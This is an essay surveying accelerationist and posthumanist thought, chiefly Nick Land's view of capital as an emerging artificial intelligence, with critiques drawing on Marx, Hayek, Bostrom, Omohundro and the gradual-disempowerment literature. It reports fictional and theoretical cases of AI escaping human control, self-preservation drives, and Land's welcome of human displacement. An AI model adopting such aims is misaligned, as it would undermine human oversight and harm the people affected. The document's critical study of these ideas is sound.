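# Accelerationist and Posthumanist Philosophies That Welcome Machine Supremacy

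## Where accelerationism came from and what its terms mean

Accelerationism is a family of views about capitalism and technology. Accelerationists hold that the economic and technical processes now changing society should go faster, or that nobody can hold them back. Accelerationism has roots in French philosophy of the 1970s, took its best-known form at an English university in the 1990s, and has since reached the technology industry. Some accelerationists expect the process to end in machine supremacy, in which machine intelligence rather than humans decides the course of events, and a few of them welcome this. They overlap with posthumanism, a label for several views that deny humans a central place, though only some posthumanists want humans replaced.

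The English philosopher Nick Land, born in 1962, is the writer most closely tied to that outcome. In his mid-1990s essay *Meltdown*, he wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". The journalist Matthew d'Ancona dates the line to 1994 in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, while Vincent Lê, who has written a book on Land, dates the essay to 1995 in *The no-human future* (Aeon, 2026).

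The sentence is phrased as a forecast and comes just after a list of dates: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010, 2011. Land presents them as thresholds on a curve. Each gap is half the one before it (256 years, then 128, then 64, down to a single year), so the remaining gaps add up to one more year and the series can never get past 2012. Robin Mackay and Ray Brassier give the same end date in their editors' introduction to Land's collected essays, *Fanged Noumena* (2011). As a dated forecast, this failed. The dates also look more like a product of the halving than of any measurement of history.

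Land was doing more than forecasting, however. The essay opens as a tale ("The story goes like this"), and Mackay and Brassier call its claim "both apocalyptic and performative as hype", meaning that the writing was supposed to help bring about what it described. Land writes that the tactics he recommends are "not remotely a question of hope, aspiration or prophecy". It is also unclear what happens to the humans. Lê reads Land as a philosopher of extinction, while parts of the essay describe people merging with machines until the word "human" no longer fits them. The sentence also contains no judgement that any of this would be good, so readers have to find that judgement elsewhere in the essay or supply it themselves.

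### From Marx to Deleuze and Guattari

Land's starting point was an old puzzle about the limits of capitalism. Karl Marx wrote that "the real barrier of capitalist production is capital itself", meaning that the limits come from inside the system. Competition forces firms to keep expanding output and to replace workers with machines, yet firms produce only where they can make a profit, and Marx thought that profit came from labour. The more labour the machines displace, the harder profit is to find, and crises follow. Most Marxists therefore expected workers to overthrow the system one day. Marx himself, in a speech of 1848, supported free trade because he thought its destructive effects would hasten the revolution by breaking up old nationalities and sharpening the conflict between classes.

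In 1972 the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari took up this idea in *Anti-Oedipus*. They argued that capitalism differs from earlier societies because it works by deterritorialization, the dissolving of fixed social arrangements. A feudal peasant owed particular work, on particular land, to a particular lord. Capitalism cuts those ties, so the worker can sell labour to anyone and anyone can buy the land. It also restores fixed arrangements, which Deleuze and Guattari called reterritorialization. Alex Williams's *Escape Velocities* (2013) gives the example of Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan, under whom deregulated markets coexisted easily with would-be Victorian family values.

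Accelerationists trace their programme to one passage in that book. Deleuze and Guattari ask which path is the revolutionary one. A country could withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin was advising poor countries to do. Or it could go further "in the movement of the market", since perhaps the dissolving has not gone far enough. It would then need to "accelerate the process", a phrase they borrow from Friedrich Nietzsche, who used it about the levelling of European man. Deleuze and Guattari phrase almost all of this as a question or a "perhaps". Land quotes the passage at length in *Meltdown* and, as Williams puts it, answered the question of whether to go further "in the affirmative".

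Land also dropped Deleuze and Guattari's cautions. Their next major work, *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980), warned against tearing down structures too suddenly, because an organism or a society needs some minimum of stability to survive. Mackay and Brassier report that Land saw this warning as a step backwards. He thought nothing in the theory required the process to stop at the point where it destroys whatever it is running through, whether a species or a civilisation.

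Land explained this using cybernetics, the study of control and feedback that the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Negative feedback cancels change, as a thermostat does. In positive feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction. For Land, deterritorialization is positive feedback at the scale of a society. He later called it "the only thing accelerationism has ever really talked about", in a passage that the website Neon Vagabond reproduces. He came to see markets and technology as a single positive feedback loop, technocapital.

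Land's second departure from Deleuze and Guattari matters more for the question of machine supremacy. They were looking for a way out of capitalism. According to *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* in Compact, Land denies that there is any deterritorialization beyond capital's own and holds that capital has absorbed every attempt to steer the process elsewhere. If he is right, the process has no human destination. In *Meltdown* he writes of capital that "Man is something for it to overcome: a problem, drag."

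### The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit

Land had been developing these ideas as a lecturer in philosophy at Warwick University, where he arrived after a doctorate on Martin Heidegger's reading of the poet Georg Trakl. His one book of the period, *The Thirst for Annihilation* (1992), was about the French writer Georges Bataille. His closest collaborator was Sadie Plant, a lecturer in cultural studies at Birmingham whose doctorate was on the Situationists, a radical avant-garde group. Their essay *Cyberpositive* (Plant and Land, 1994), which they first presented at a 1992 symposium on drug culture, already contains the phrases "loss of control" and "an age of crackups and melt-downs".

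In 1995 Warwick gave Plant a research fellowship and promised her a research centre. She brought a group of her Birmingham students with her, and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) dates its founding to that October. Most of what outsiders know of its early years comes from *Renegade Academia* (2009), a feature the music critic Simon Reynolds had written a decade earlier after visiting the group. The university had expected something like internet studies, but the members mixed Wiener's cybernetics with Deleuze and Guattari, chaos theory, dance music and science fiction, and called the result theory-fiction. They re-enacted a conference paper for Reynolds with three cassette players. One looped a string of words like an incantation, another played a woman reading a prose poem in a deadpan voice, and the third played a human voice with the vowels removed.

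The CCRU mixed fiction with theory. It credited many of its ideas to a nonexistent Professor Barker, though Land told Reynolds that they would now be "a bit reluctant" to call him imaginary. The group later used the word "hyperstition" for fictions that help to make themselves real. The novel that mattered most to Land was William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984). In it, an artificial intelligence called Wintermute manipulates a team of humans into freeing it and reuniting it with the other half of a more powerful AI, which its makers had divided to keep it under control. Mackay and Brassier say that Land found in this plot an almost complete counterpart to his own theory. *Meltdown* borrows Gibson's "Turing cops", the police who hold AIs in check. In Land's version, an AI arrives to find them waiting and "has to be cunning from the start". Land calls everything humans use to protect themselves,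 from the state to personal identity, the Human Security System, and he treats it as an obstacle.

Plant left abruptly in March 1997. Mark Fisher, a member who later became a well-known critic of capitalism, recalled in Verso's *They can be different in the future too* that Land largely shaped the unit afterwards. Her departure also left the paperwork for the centre unfinished, so Andrew Benjamin, the department's director of graduate studies, could tell Reynolds that the CCRU had never officially existed, although an office down the corridor had its name on the door. The members believed that the philosophy department wanted them gone. Benjamin said the explanation was "so pedestrian". The two accounts are compatible. Colleagues did not regard what Land was publishing as philosophy, so it did not count in the department's research assessment, and by the group's account Land felt obliged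 to resign. He left in 1998. The CCRU carried on in rooms above a shop in nearby Leamington Spa and faded out in the early 2000s.

Around the turn of the century, after a period of heavy amphetamine use, Land had a breakdown and dropped out of public view. He resurfaced in Shanghai as a journalist and wrote a guidebook to the city's 2010 World Expo. He then became, with the American blogger Curtis Yarvin, one of the leading writers of neoreaction, an online movement that rejects democracy and equality. The two did not meet in person until February 2026.

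Readers disagree about how much of Nick Land's later thought was present from the start. In his first essays he attacked nationalism, racism and patriarchy, and looked to a militant feminism to bring them down. Mackay and Brassier point out that in one essay he dismissed the complete surrender of social decisions to the market as a "megalomaniac fantasy", yet he later seems to venerate that surrender. They nevertheless find a "startling consistency" in his work. Lê also finds it consistent, as a lifelong campaign against the assumption that reality revolves around human beings. Around 1988 Land thought revolution would break that assumption, and by 1993 he thought capitalism would do it better. McKenzie Wark, in Verso's *On Nick Land*, declines to read the later positions back into the early work, because any line of thought could have developed in several ways. Fisher (2013), in *Mark Fisher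 on Nick Land*, wrote that "Land was our Nietzsche", meaning that he had the same odd mixture of the reactionary and the futuristic. The record fits both Lê and Wark, since Land was hostile throughout to treating human interests as the measure of things, but his politics moved from left to right. Rejecting neoreaction therefore does not answer his claims about machines.

### One word, four meanings

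The name "accelerationism" came from Benjamin Noys, a British critical theorist, not from the CCRU. He introduced it in a 2010 book as a criticism of 1970s work by the French thinkers Deleuze and Guattari, Jean-François Lyotard and Jean Baudrillard. In the passage that Williams quotes, Noys has them reply to Marx that "we must crash through this barrier by turning capitalism against itself", and he sums up their attitude as "the worse the better". According to Lê, Noys did not mention Land by name in the 2010 book and made the connection explicit only in *Malign Velocities* (2014). By then, as the essay *A Marxist heresy?* recounts, writers on the left had taken up the label and were using it approvingly.

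The name has since spread to people who agree on very little. They are easiest to tell apart by who or what ends up in control. In Land's philosophy, it is technocapital, to which humans are no longer useful. Left accelerationists, including Williams, want people to be in control, and would take over the technology that capitalism has built and put it to collective use.

It is less clear whether effective accelerationism, or e/acc, welcomes machine supremacy. Two pseudonymous Twitter users coined the name in 2022 for a movement that wants AI and energy use to grow as fast as possible. The investor Marc Andreessen, who identified himself with it, insists that the "techno-capital machine works for us", which is close to the opposite of what Land believes. Yet Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, describes the movement's aim as spreading through the universe human consciousness "or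 whatever replaces that consciousness", which leaves room for something other than humans to take over.

In its remaining use, "accelerationism" refers to a strategy of white supremacists who commit murder in the hope of setting off a collapse, from which they expect an ethnically pure state to emerge. The man who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 used the word in a heading of his manifesto. When the head of Australia's security service listed "accelerationists" among the country's terrorist threats in 2024, he meant people like this. Their strategy does not involve machines and is a separate subject.

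Noys sees both e/acc and the far-right attacks as evidence that right-wing accelerationism is durable. Lê thinks that e/acc and the attackers have both misunderstood Land. Lê has the better case on the attackers, because the tactic they share with the other groups, making things worse to force a break, is part of Noys's 2010 definition and much older than Land. The question is more open for e/acc, because Noys says that the movement borrows ideas directly from Land.

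### Predicting, accepting, wanting and working for machine supremacy

Even within Land's philosophy, one word covers several attitudes to machine supremacy. Someone who predicts it is making a factual claim and may dread the outcome. Accepting it means giving up resistance because resistance looks futile or the loss looks bearable. Someone who wants it thinks the world would be better that way. Working for it means acting to bring it about, by building, funding, persuading or helping a machine evade human controls.

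Each step from one of these positions to the next needs a further premise. Going from prediction to acceptance requires assuming that nothing people do will change the outcome. Going from acceptance to wanting the outcome requires a claim about value, which a forecast cannot provide. People accept that they will die, for example, without coming to want it. Someone who wants the outcome still needs reasons to think that helping to bring it about would make a difference and be permissible.

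Accelerationist writing often leaves these premises out. In his 2017 essay *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land argues that societies are losing the capacity to decide anything, so that "events increasingly just happen" and "Doing anything, at this point, would take too long." This is a prediction, but Land treats accepting it as if that needed no argument. A writer in the art magazine Spike goes further and suggests that Land's scenario has "in some sense, already arrived", in the form of weaker minds and unprotected workers. But those are ordinary social harms, and people can still legislate about them.

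The shift from observing to helping is clearest in Mackay and Brassier's account of Land's work in the 1990s. They write that Land had come to think the task was to observe an alien intelligence making itself real, and the same sentence adds that the task was also to join in and so "continually intensify and accelerate" this process. They call acceleration one of the most problematic notions in his work, because Land always denied that human will drives history. If the process needs human help, people could withhold it, so the outcome is not certain.

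An accelerationist can escape the dilemma by holding that the outcome is fixed but that human effort can bring it about sooner. They then need a reason to prefer sooner to later, and inevitability cannot be that reason. In Mackay and Brassier's judgement, Land himself had concluded by 2011 that nobody can reach the process by an act of will, and perhaps that nobody can even speed it up.

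## Capital as an artificial intelligence

Land thinks nobody can steer capital, and he believes that capital is itself a kind of artificial intelligence. In *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, Land (2014) told a conference that the identity in the title was the one question behind twenty years of his work. Teleology concerns ends or purposes, and Land thinks capitalism and AI have the same end and are one process at two stages of development.

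Land worked this out in three essays: *Circuitries* (1992), *Machinic Desire* (1993) and *Meltdown*, which he presented at a Warwick conference in May 1994 and the CCRU printed three years later. In these essays he mixes Freud, cybernetics and science fiction, and rarely argues step by step. *Teleoplexy*, a drier restatement, appeared in 2014 in *#ACCELERATE#*, Mackay and Avanessian's anthology of accelerationist writing. His 2017 introduction to accelerationism is a popular version. The argument below is put together from all five texts.

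1. Markets process information. Prices combine what millions of people know about costs and wants, and competition selects the firms and techniques that do best at those prices.
2. Competition forces firms to put their profits back into better means of production, such as tools, machines and software.
3. Improving the means of production began as a way of getting other things. It becomes what production is for.
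4. The resulting loop has a direction, towards more productive power and more intelligence, although no person chose it.
5. People belong to the loop as workers, owners and consumers only until something else can do those jobs better.

If all this is right, capital is already a primitive artificial intelligence, and it is growing into the machines that computer scientists build.

### How the loop works

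Land takes his account of markets from the Austrian School, a tradition of free-market economics that began in Vienna in the 1870s. In 1945, Friedrich Hayek, its best-known member, used the example of tin to explain how prices work. Suppose a mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for the metal. The price goes up, and users of tin worldwide cut back, though hardly any of them know why it rose. In *Machinic Desire*, Land calls markets the "immanent intelligence" of the productive system, meaning that the intelligence lies in the buying and selling, not in anyone who oversees it.

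An older Austrian, Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, supplied the idea of reinvestment. He pointed out that indirect methods of production often yield more. A farmer who wants water can walk to the spring and drink from his hands, spend a day carving a bucket, or spend many days laying a wooden pipe to his house. Each more indirect method takes more work at the start and brings more water later. In *Teleoplexy*, Land argues that saving and technology are a single activity in this process, because both divert resources from consumption into equipment.

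The farmer stops when he has enough water, but a firm in a competitive market has to keep improving its equipment because a rival that does so will undersell it. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Lê argues that each round of improvement funds the next, so that improving the means of production becomes an end in itself. Lê calls this means-ends reversal, and Land told him that he agreed with "a huge amount" of it. Competition also determines what counts as an improvement, since firms bet on different technologies and lower costs and higher profits show which bets were right.

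Lê compares the reversal with instrumental convergence, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. They argue that a machine with almost any goal will seek certain things that help it reach that goal, such as resources. But in their account the machine keeps its original goal, and Lê admits that neither goes as far as he does.

Land coined the word "teleoplexy" for purposes that have twisted back on themselves in this way. Tools ordinarily serve people's purposes, but under teleoplexy their purpose is to make more and better tools. Land says that critics of modernity have always complained of this inversion. He accepts their description and calls the inversion a "robot rebellion". He relates teleoplexy to what biologists call teleonomy, the appearance of purpose in something nobody designed, such as an eye. He also says that teleoplexy comes in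 degrees, like temperature, and is "indistinguishable from intelligence". He writes that accelerationism must eventually measure it "or disintegrate trying". He offers no measure, but suggests that computerised financial markets are already developing one.

The most notorious sentence of *Machinic Desire* describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". *Teleoplexy* contains a version of this idea that does not require time travel. A share price is an estimate of future profits, and it determines where money goes today. Expectations about future machines therefore help to fund them. But these expectations exist in the present and can be wrong. Many investors in the British railway boom of the 1840s paid for lines that were never built.

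Land argues that people let this happen partly because the Human Security System protects them mainly against attack from outside. *Machinic Desire* starts from Freud's picture of the simplest organism, a blob of living matter with a skin that shields it from outside shocks but not from its own drives. Land compares the organism to a city state that is fairly safe from attack but open to insurgency, and he extends the picture to the self and the nation. Capital gets past these defences because it works through what people already want. In Land's view, even the very rich are not really in charge. Someone who strives to double ten billion dollars can hardly need the money, so Land does not put the behaviour down to personal greed. He calls such a person a "servo-mechanism", a part that carries out a control signal.

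Land's model for the last step, in which the human parts drop out, comes from a theory about the origin of life. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed that the first things to copy themselves were clay crystals. Organic molecules formed on them, gradually took over the copying and eventually no longer needed the clay. Land borrows the comparison from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who likened machines to the organic molecules and humans to the clay. *Meltdown* traces how the worker's role changed as machine operation moved from pedals and levers, to the timed assembly line, to artificial environments that capture a worker's smallest adjustments. Companies that train AI models on records of human work are doing something close to the last of these. By 2017, Land had summed up the idea by calling mankind the loop's "temporary host, not its master."

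### Runaway growth in numbers

In *Circuitries*, Land distinguishes short-range from long-range runaway positive feedback. An example of the short-range kind is the howl of a microphone placed too near its loudspeaker, which gets louder until the amplifier reaches its limit. A long-range runaway redesigns itself as it grows, and Land's argument requires capitalism to be of this kind. He complains that Norbert Wiener's heirs treated every runaway as short-range, and he quotes one who wrote that unchecked positive feedback eventually destroys the system.

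Land offers no equations, so the following calculation is only an illustration. If a stock of capital K grows at a steady 5% a year, it doubles about every 14 years. If better machines also speed up the improvement of machines, so that the growth rate rises in proportion to K, then dK/dt = aK², where a is a constant. The solution is K = K₀/(1 − aK₀t), where K₀ is the initial stock and t is the time in years. Setting aK₀ to 0.05 makes both economies begin with 5% growth.

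| Year | Steady 5% growth | Growth rate rises with the stock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 19 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 20 | 2.7 | no finite value |

In the accelerating economy, the first doubling takes ten years. Growth has by then reached 10% a year, so the next doubling takes five years and the one after that two and a half. Infinitely many doublings fit in before year 20, when the formula divides by zero. No real stock of machines can be infinite, so the equation must stop being true before then.

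The dates in *Meltdown* follow the same pattern, with each gap half as long as the one before. Land writes that they lie on a "logistic" curve. In mathematics, a logistic curve is an S-shaped curve that climbs steeply and then levels off. Land's critics would want to know whether capital levels off too.

### Selection and intelligence

The blogger thedangerousmaybe, in *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence*, finds Land's thesis hard to classify because it looks like an empirical claim, yet Land tends to assert it as an identity, close to a tautology. Land supports this suspicion in his 2017 essay, where he writes that whatever consistently feeds social acceleration will "necessarily, or by essence, be capital". By that rule, a planned economy that outgrew every market economy would count as capital too. Nothing could then refute the thesis, and it would no longer show whether firms, wages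 and stock exchanges lead to superhuman machines, so only the empirical version is worth testing.

In his 2014 talk, Land supported the idea that capital is an artificial intelligence by pointing to a resemblance between fields. The writer Kevin Kelly had collected cases of order without a designer in his book *Out of Control*. The biologist Stuart Kauffman had generated circuits almost at random and seen orderly behaviour emerge, and roboticists had produced such behaviour by combining simple parts. Free-market economists were describing economies in similar terms. The resemblance is real, but it shows only that order can arise without a planner, as it does in a hurricane, which nobody considers intelligent.

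Nobody is in charge of a market, but that does not count against Land. No neuron is in charge of a brain, and ant colonies find short routes to food that no single ant worked out. Markets likewise solve problems that no participant could solve alone.

The comparison with a brain also fails for other reasons. Neurons belong to one body, which lives or dies as a whole, so evolution has shaped them to work together, whereas firms often profit from each other's failure. A brain can also compare two courses of action and choose one before trying either, but in a market the better one emerges after firms have tried both and some have gone bankrupt. Any foresight in the system belongs to the people, and increasingly the software, making the investment decisions. Ludwig von Mises, another Austrian economist, took a similar view. Land admires the systematic vision of Mises's *Human Action* more than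 anything in Hayek, but as Lê pointed out to him, Mises rejected the idea of the market as an autonomous machine and traced everything in it to the decisions of individuals.

It is also unclear what capital's goal would be. Competition selects for profit. Better machinery is one way to make a profit, but a firm can also buy up its competitors or lobby for a tariff, and a landlord can collect a higher rent because the city has built a railway station nearby. Selection for profit favours better means of production only where competition and the law block these easier routes. Capital is therefore goal-directed in roughly the sense that natural selection is, which has produced parasites as well as intelligent animals. "Intelligence" fairly describes how markets solve problems, but it is misleading if it suggests a plan or a single aim that the whole system would defend.

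### What capital needs from people and states

Lê says that competition compels producers to reinvest "the vast bulk" of their profits, but the link between profit and reinvestment is weaker than that. Investment takes roughly a quarter of world output, and much of it only replaces worn-out equipment, while households consume more than half. Land conceded the point in the same conversation when he complained that societies treat capitalism as a goose that lays golden eggs, and spend the eggs on other projects instead of on more capitalism. If they can keep doing that, the means of production have not fully become the ends, because people still use some of what is produced for their own purposes.

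An economy needs buyers, but they need not be consumers, or even human, so a lack of human demand would not necessarily stop it from growing. Firms sell to other firms, and the chain of orders usually ends with someone who wants a meal or a flat, but the economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky denied in 1905 that it had to. He imagined machines replacing every worker but one, and argued that output could still grow as long as the owners spent their profits on machines for making more machines. Rosa Luxemburg and other Marxists thought this absurd, since they could not see why capitalists would keep investing with no final customer in view. His arithmetic holds up, but an economy also needs owners with a reason to continue, and those are still people, or companies and funds that act for people.

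Owners, in turn, depend on states. A share in a company is a claim that courts enforce, and limited liability, patents and currency are legal arrangements that a legislature can change. In *The Future Takes Care of Itself*, an essay in the magazine EPOCH, Tyler objects that Land's talk of machinic process obscures labour, law, colonial violence and class conflict, so that exploitation starts to look like a necessary effect of something larger. This is a fair criticism of *Meltdown*, where Land treats governments mainly as police. He does discuss the law in *Teleoplexy*, but he describes the legal concepts of person and property as leftovers that hide how far capital has already become automatic.

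Land has since made further concessions. He told Lê that free-market economists are naive to set politics aside, because a theory of capitalism has to explain how capital defends itself politically. (He discusses Curtis Yarvin's neoreactionary answer, a state organised as a company, but values the question behind it more than Yarvin's conclusions.) He also said that societies can contain capitalism. Following the anthropologist Pierre Clastres, he suggested that every human society is partly a mechanism for fending it off, and that China had been extraordinarily good at this. In his account, capitalism broke out among the quarrelling city states of northern Italy because nobody there could stop it. A military engineer could take an invention from one city to the next, and a city that bought it gained an advantage over its neighbours. He concluded that capitalism is "basically the exploitation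 of the coordination problem".

If capital wins because governments fail to act together, the outcome depends on how well they cooperate, which varies. In February 1942 the United States government ended the manufacture of civilian cars, and the factories switched to making tanks and aircraft. Land could answer that fear of rival powers drove the decision, and that the same fear usually makes states build faster. It often does, but governments have also shut down profitable production without a war. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

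Lê himself keeps the stronger view. He describes communism, fascism and social democracy as attempts at a "friendly AI", meaning attempts to tame or abolish capital, and he thinks politics can speed capital up or slow it down but can never leave the track. It is hard to see what would count as evidence for this. If a society slowed capital down for its whole existence, Lê could still say it had stayed on the track, though the difference between slowing capital and stopping it would not matter to the people living there.

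### Whether the loop saturates

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot found that the accelerating equation fitted estimates of world population over some two thousand years almost exactly. More people had produced more inventions, which increased the food supply and allowed the population to grow further. They calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Growth instead peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, because people began to have fewer children as they became richer, which the equation's close fit to earlier data had given no reason to expect. In the mid-2020s the population was a little over eight billion.

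Early growth is a poor guide to whether a ceiling exists. Suppose, for illustration, that some resource caps the stock in the earlier steady 5% economy at ten times its starting size. On a logistic curve, the first doubling takes about 16 years instead of 14, a difference that would be easy to miss. The economy reaches half its ceiling around year 44 and has almost stopped growing by year 100.

Machines could still close the loop that families broke. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, shows that if capital can take over research as well as production, the equations permit infinite output in a finite time. It also shows that a single bottleneck can hold back an economy that has automated nearly everything else, because growth ultimately depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve. Land's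 long-range runaway assumes that every bottleneck will be overcome in turn. Past success in removing bottlenecks makes that assumption more reasonable than it sounds, but does not guarantee that the next one can be removed.

The philosopher Linartas Tuomas thinks Land overlooks the limits that capital creates for itself. In *Akseleracijos ekstazė* ("The Ecstasy of Acceleration"), Tuomas (2022) accepts that automation is real, but he counters Land's technological singularity with the threat of the climate crisis and doubts that capital has broken free of human beings. Climate change does not refute Land by itself, because it could slow or redirect growth without ending it, but it shows that a process can change the conditions it depends on before prices reflect the change.

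Land was more careful about this in *Teleoplexy* than in most of his writing. He concedes that explosions last only "in the most radically anomalous cases". He also allows that a state, or a project to build a friendly AI, might abort his "Techonomic Singularity", the point at which the price system begins to direct its own improvement. He adds that even if research ended in a negative answer, it would still yield a good ecological theory of the age of human dominance. These concessions make the runaway a hypothesis about an unusual process, and Land had not justified the certainty with which he wrote about it three years later.

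### The same description without the welcome

Several writers accept much of Land's description but draw a different moral from it. One is the science fiction author Charles Stross, who gave a keynote called "Dude, you broke the future!" at a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017. According to Boing Boing (2017), he regards corporations as "slow AIs", machines built by people to optimise for one kind of growth above any ethical consideration. He suspects that the technology billionaires who dread a runaway AI are projecting onto computers their fear of the companies they nominally command.

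Stross is talking about companies, and Land about the market as a whole. The difference matters in practice because a company has directors and a registered address, and a court can dissolve it, whereas technocapital is not a legal entity that anyone can sue. A commenter in MetaFilter's *Dude you broke the future* (2018) objected that even a company is a poor match for the paperclip maximiser, the imaginary AI that turns the whole world into paperclips. Such a machine pursues its goal whatever anyone else does, but companies have to adapt to customers, competitors and the law. The objection is sound as far as it goes, but companies can adapt to the law by paying to have it rewritten, so their responsiveness doesn't guarantee that they serve the people they respond to.

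The psychiatrist Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) explains how a system can harm everyone in it even though nobody wants it to. In his example, a lake has a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so none of them makes any money. A filter costs $300 a month, and if all the farmers install one, each earns $700. But a farmer who then switches his off earns $999 while the others drop to $699, which gives them a reason to copy him. Alexander generalises that when competitors can gain an edge by sacrificing something they value, those who make the sacrifice displace those who refuse. He calls this Moloch, a name taken from a poem by Allen Ginsberg.

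This is the coordination problem that Land credits with the birth of capitalism. Alexander discusses Land and agrees with him about where unrestrained competition leads, but regards the result as a horror. He lists four things that have held it back so far: spare resources, the physical limits of human bodies, firms' need to please customers and workers, and deliberate cooperation. He fears that new technology will erode the first three. He ends by hoping for a superintelligence that shares human values and could end the competition for good. That would be a form of machine supremacy too, so he disagrees with Land chiefly about which values the machine should have.

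The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi made a less dramatic version of the comparison in *The Economist* in 2023, likening AI language models to markets and bureaucracies. All of these are impersonal systems that condense vast, scattered human knowledge into a usable form, such as a price or an official category. Farrell and Shalizi argued that people have lived with such systems since the industrial revolution at the latest, so the singularity may have happened two centuries ago. They compared the systems to H. P. Lovecraft's shoggoths, monstrous, shapeless slaves that turn on their makers. Land had already used the shoggoth in *Teleoplexy*, where he calls the rule of capital a "shoggothic insurgency".

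Farrell and Shalizi, though, see these systems as social technologies, not creatures with purposes. In a 2025 article in *Science*, they, Alison Gopnik and James Evans applied the same idea to large AI models, comparing them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Societies have long struggled to make such inventions bearable, for example through labour law and regulators. Their view fits the history of markets better than Land's does, because it explains why capitalism works so differently in different countries. It is less reassuring about AI that acts by itself, because an AI agent can carry out a plan and a price cannot. Earlier social technologies did not go from summarising human knowledge to acting in the economy.

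In 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues took up that step in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and states have served human interests as well as they have partly because people control them explicitly, through means such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because these institutions have needed people. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and content, while one funded by oil can neglect them. If AI takes over most labour and decision-making, every state could come to resemble the oil state, and companies would have less reason to care what workers or ordinary customers think. This could happen without any AI seizing power or breaking a rule, and the losses of human influence would reinforce each other, because economic power brings political influence and both shape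 culture.

Their argument weakens the most natural reply to Land, that capital cannot do without human beings. Capital has needed them so far, but that dependence is technological and could end as technology changes. Unlike Land, Kulveit and his colleagues treat the outcome as avoidable. They propose that societies measure how much influence people still have over their institutions, limit the influence of AI where it grows too large, and strengthen citizens' means of intervening. They would count the permanent loss of human influence as a catastrophe even if output kept growing, whereas Land sees it as capital shedding a handicap. The five premises do not support either verdict over the other. Land's verdict also depends on the claim that an intelligence can have no better goal than its own increase.

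## Whether a superior intelligence would keep goals given by humans

Land's claim contradicts a common assumption among AI safety researchers, that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still want almost anything. Bostrom (2012) named this the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. The word "orthogonal" treats intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, where a possible agent can sit at more or less any point. One of Bostrom's examples is a machine that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

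Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and matching means to ends. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational, but Bostrom takes no position on this, because the man could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom argues similarly that even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational agent, a machine might plan superbly yet lack whatever faculty recognises them.

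The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguishes weak and strong forms of the thesis. The weak form is that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist. The strong form adds that such an agent involves no special difficulty beyond whatever makes its goal hard to compute. Yudkowsky imagines an alien who credibly offers people a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no trouble thinking about how to make a lot of paperclips. They would estimate how many each plan would yield and look for the best one. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same.

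Neither form is a forecast about the machines that companies will build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the modest claim about what is possible, then reason as if they had shown that intelligence and motivation will be almost unrelated in practice. Bostrom was more careful, noting that his thesis concerns logical possibility and does not mean it is easy to give a machine a chosen goal.

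Some critics hope that intelligence would improve a machine's morals. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* suggests that an agent vastly cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann might work out that some things, such as covering the world in paperclips, aren't worth doing. Land also thinks that intelligence shapes goals, but he does not expect it to make anyone more moral.

### Means that become ends

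Land built his case on work by his opponents. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro called these tendencies drives and expected them to appear unless designers deliberately counteracted them. A machine that makes paperclips, for example, cannot make any after someone has switched it off, and it can make more with more steel. This is the instrumental convergence that Lê compared with capital's reversal of means and ends.

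Land replied in *Against Orthogonality*, a post on his blog Outside in, that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". *Of Machines and Monkeys*, by the blogger Malcolm Pollack (2017), reproduces the passage. Land points out that even believers in orthogonality expect nearly every advanced intelligence to have these drives. He claims that nature has only produced final values by "hypertrophy of an instrumental value", the overgrowth of something that began as a means. Sexual desire, for instance, evolved because it led to reproduction, and people now want sex for itself. Intelligence is the means that improves all the others, so Land expects a self-improving machine to come to want more intelligence above everything else.

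His first point gives his conclusion little support. Nearly everyone wants money, but people spend it on very different things. Agents that all want steel and electricity could likewise want them for very different purposes. Without some further goal, a machine would have no instrumental reason to gather steel or electricity.

The second point may be historically right. Pollack, who disagrees with Land, finds it plausible that love, loyalty and justice all began as adaptations that helped people pass on their genes. But if so, these means have turned into many different ends, most of which have little to do with becoming more intelligent. Land also cites evolution's failure to keep humans devoted to spreading their genes as evidence that an intelligence outgrows the goals it starts with. Yudkowsky takes the same failure as a warning that a machine may not end up wanting what its makers trained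 it to want. The example supports Yudkowsky's conclusion at least as well as Land's, since people who use contraception still have the desire for sex that evolved because it led to reproduction.

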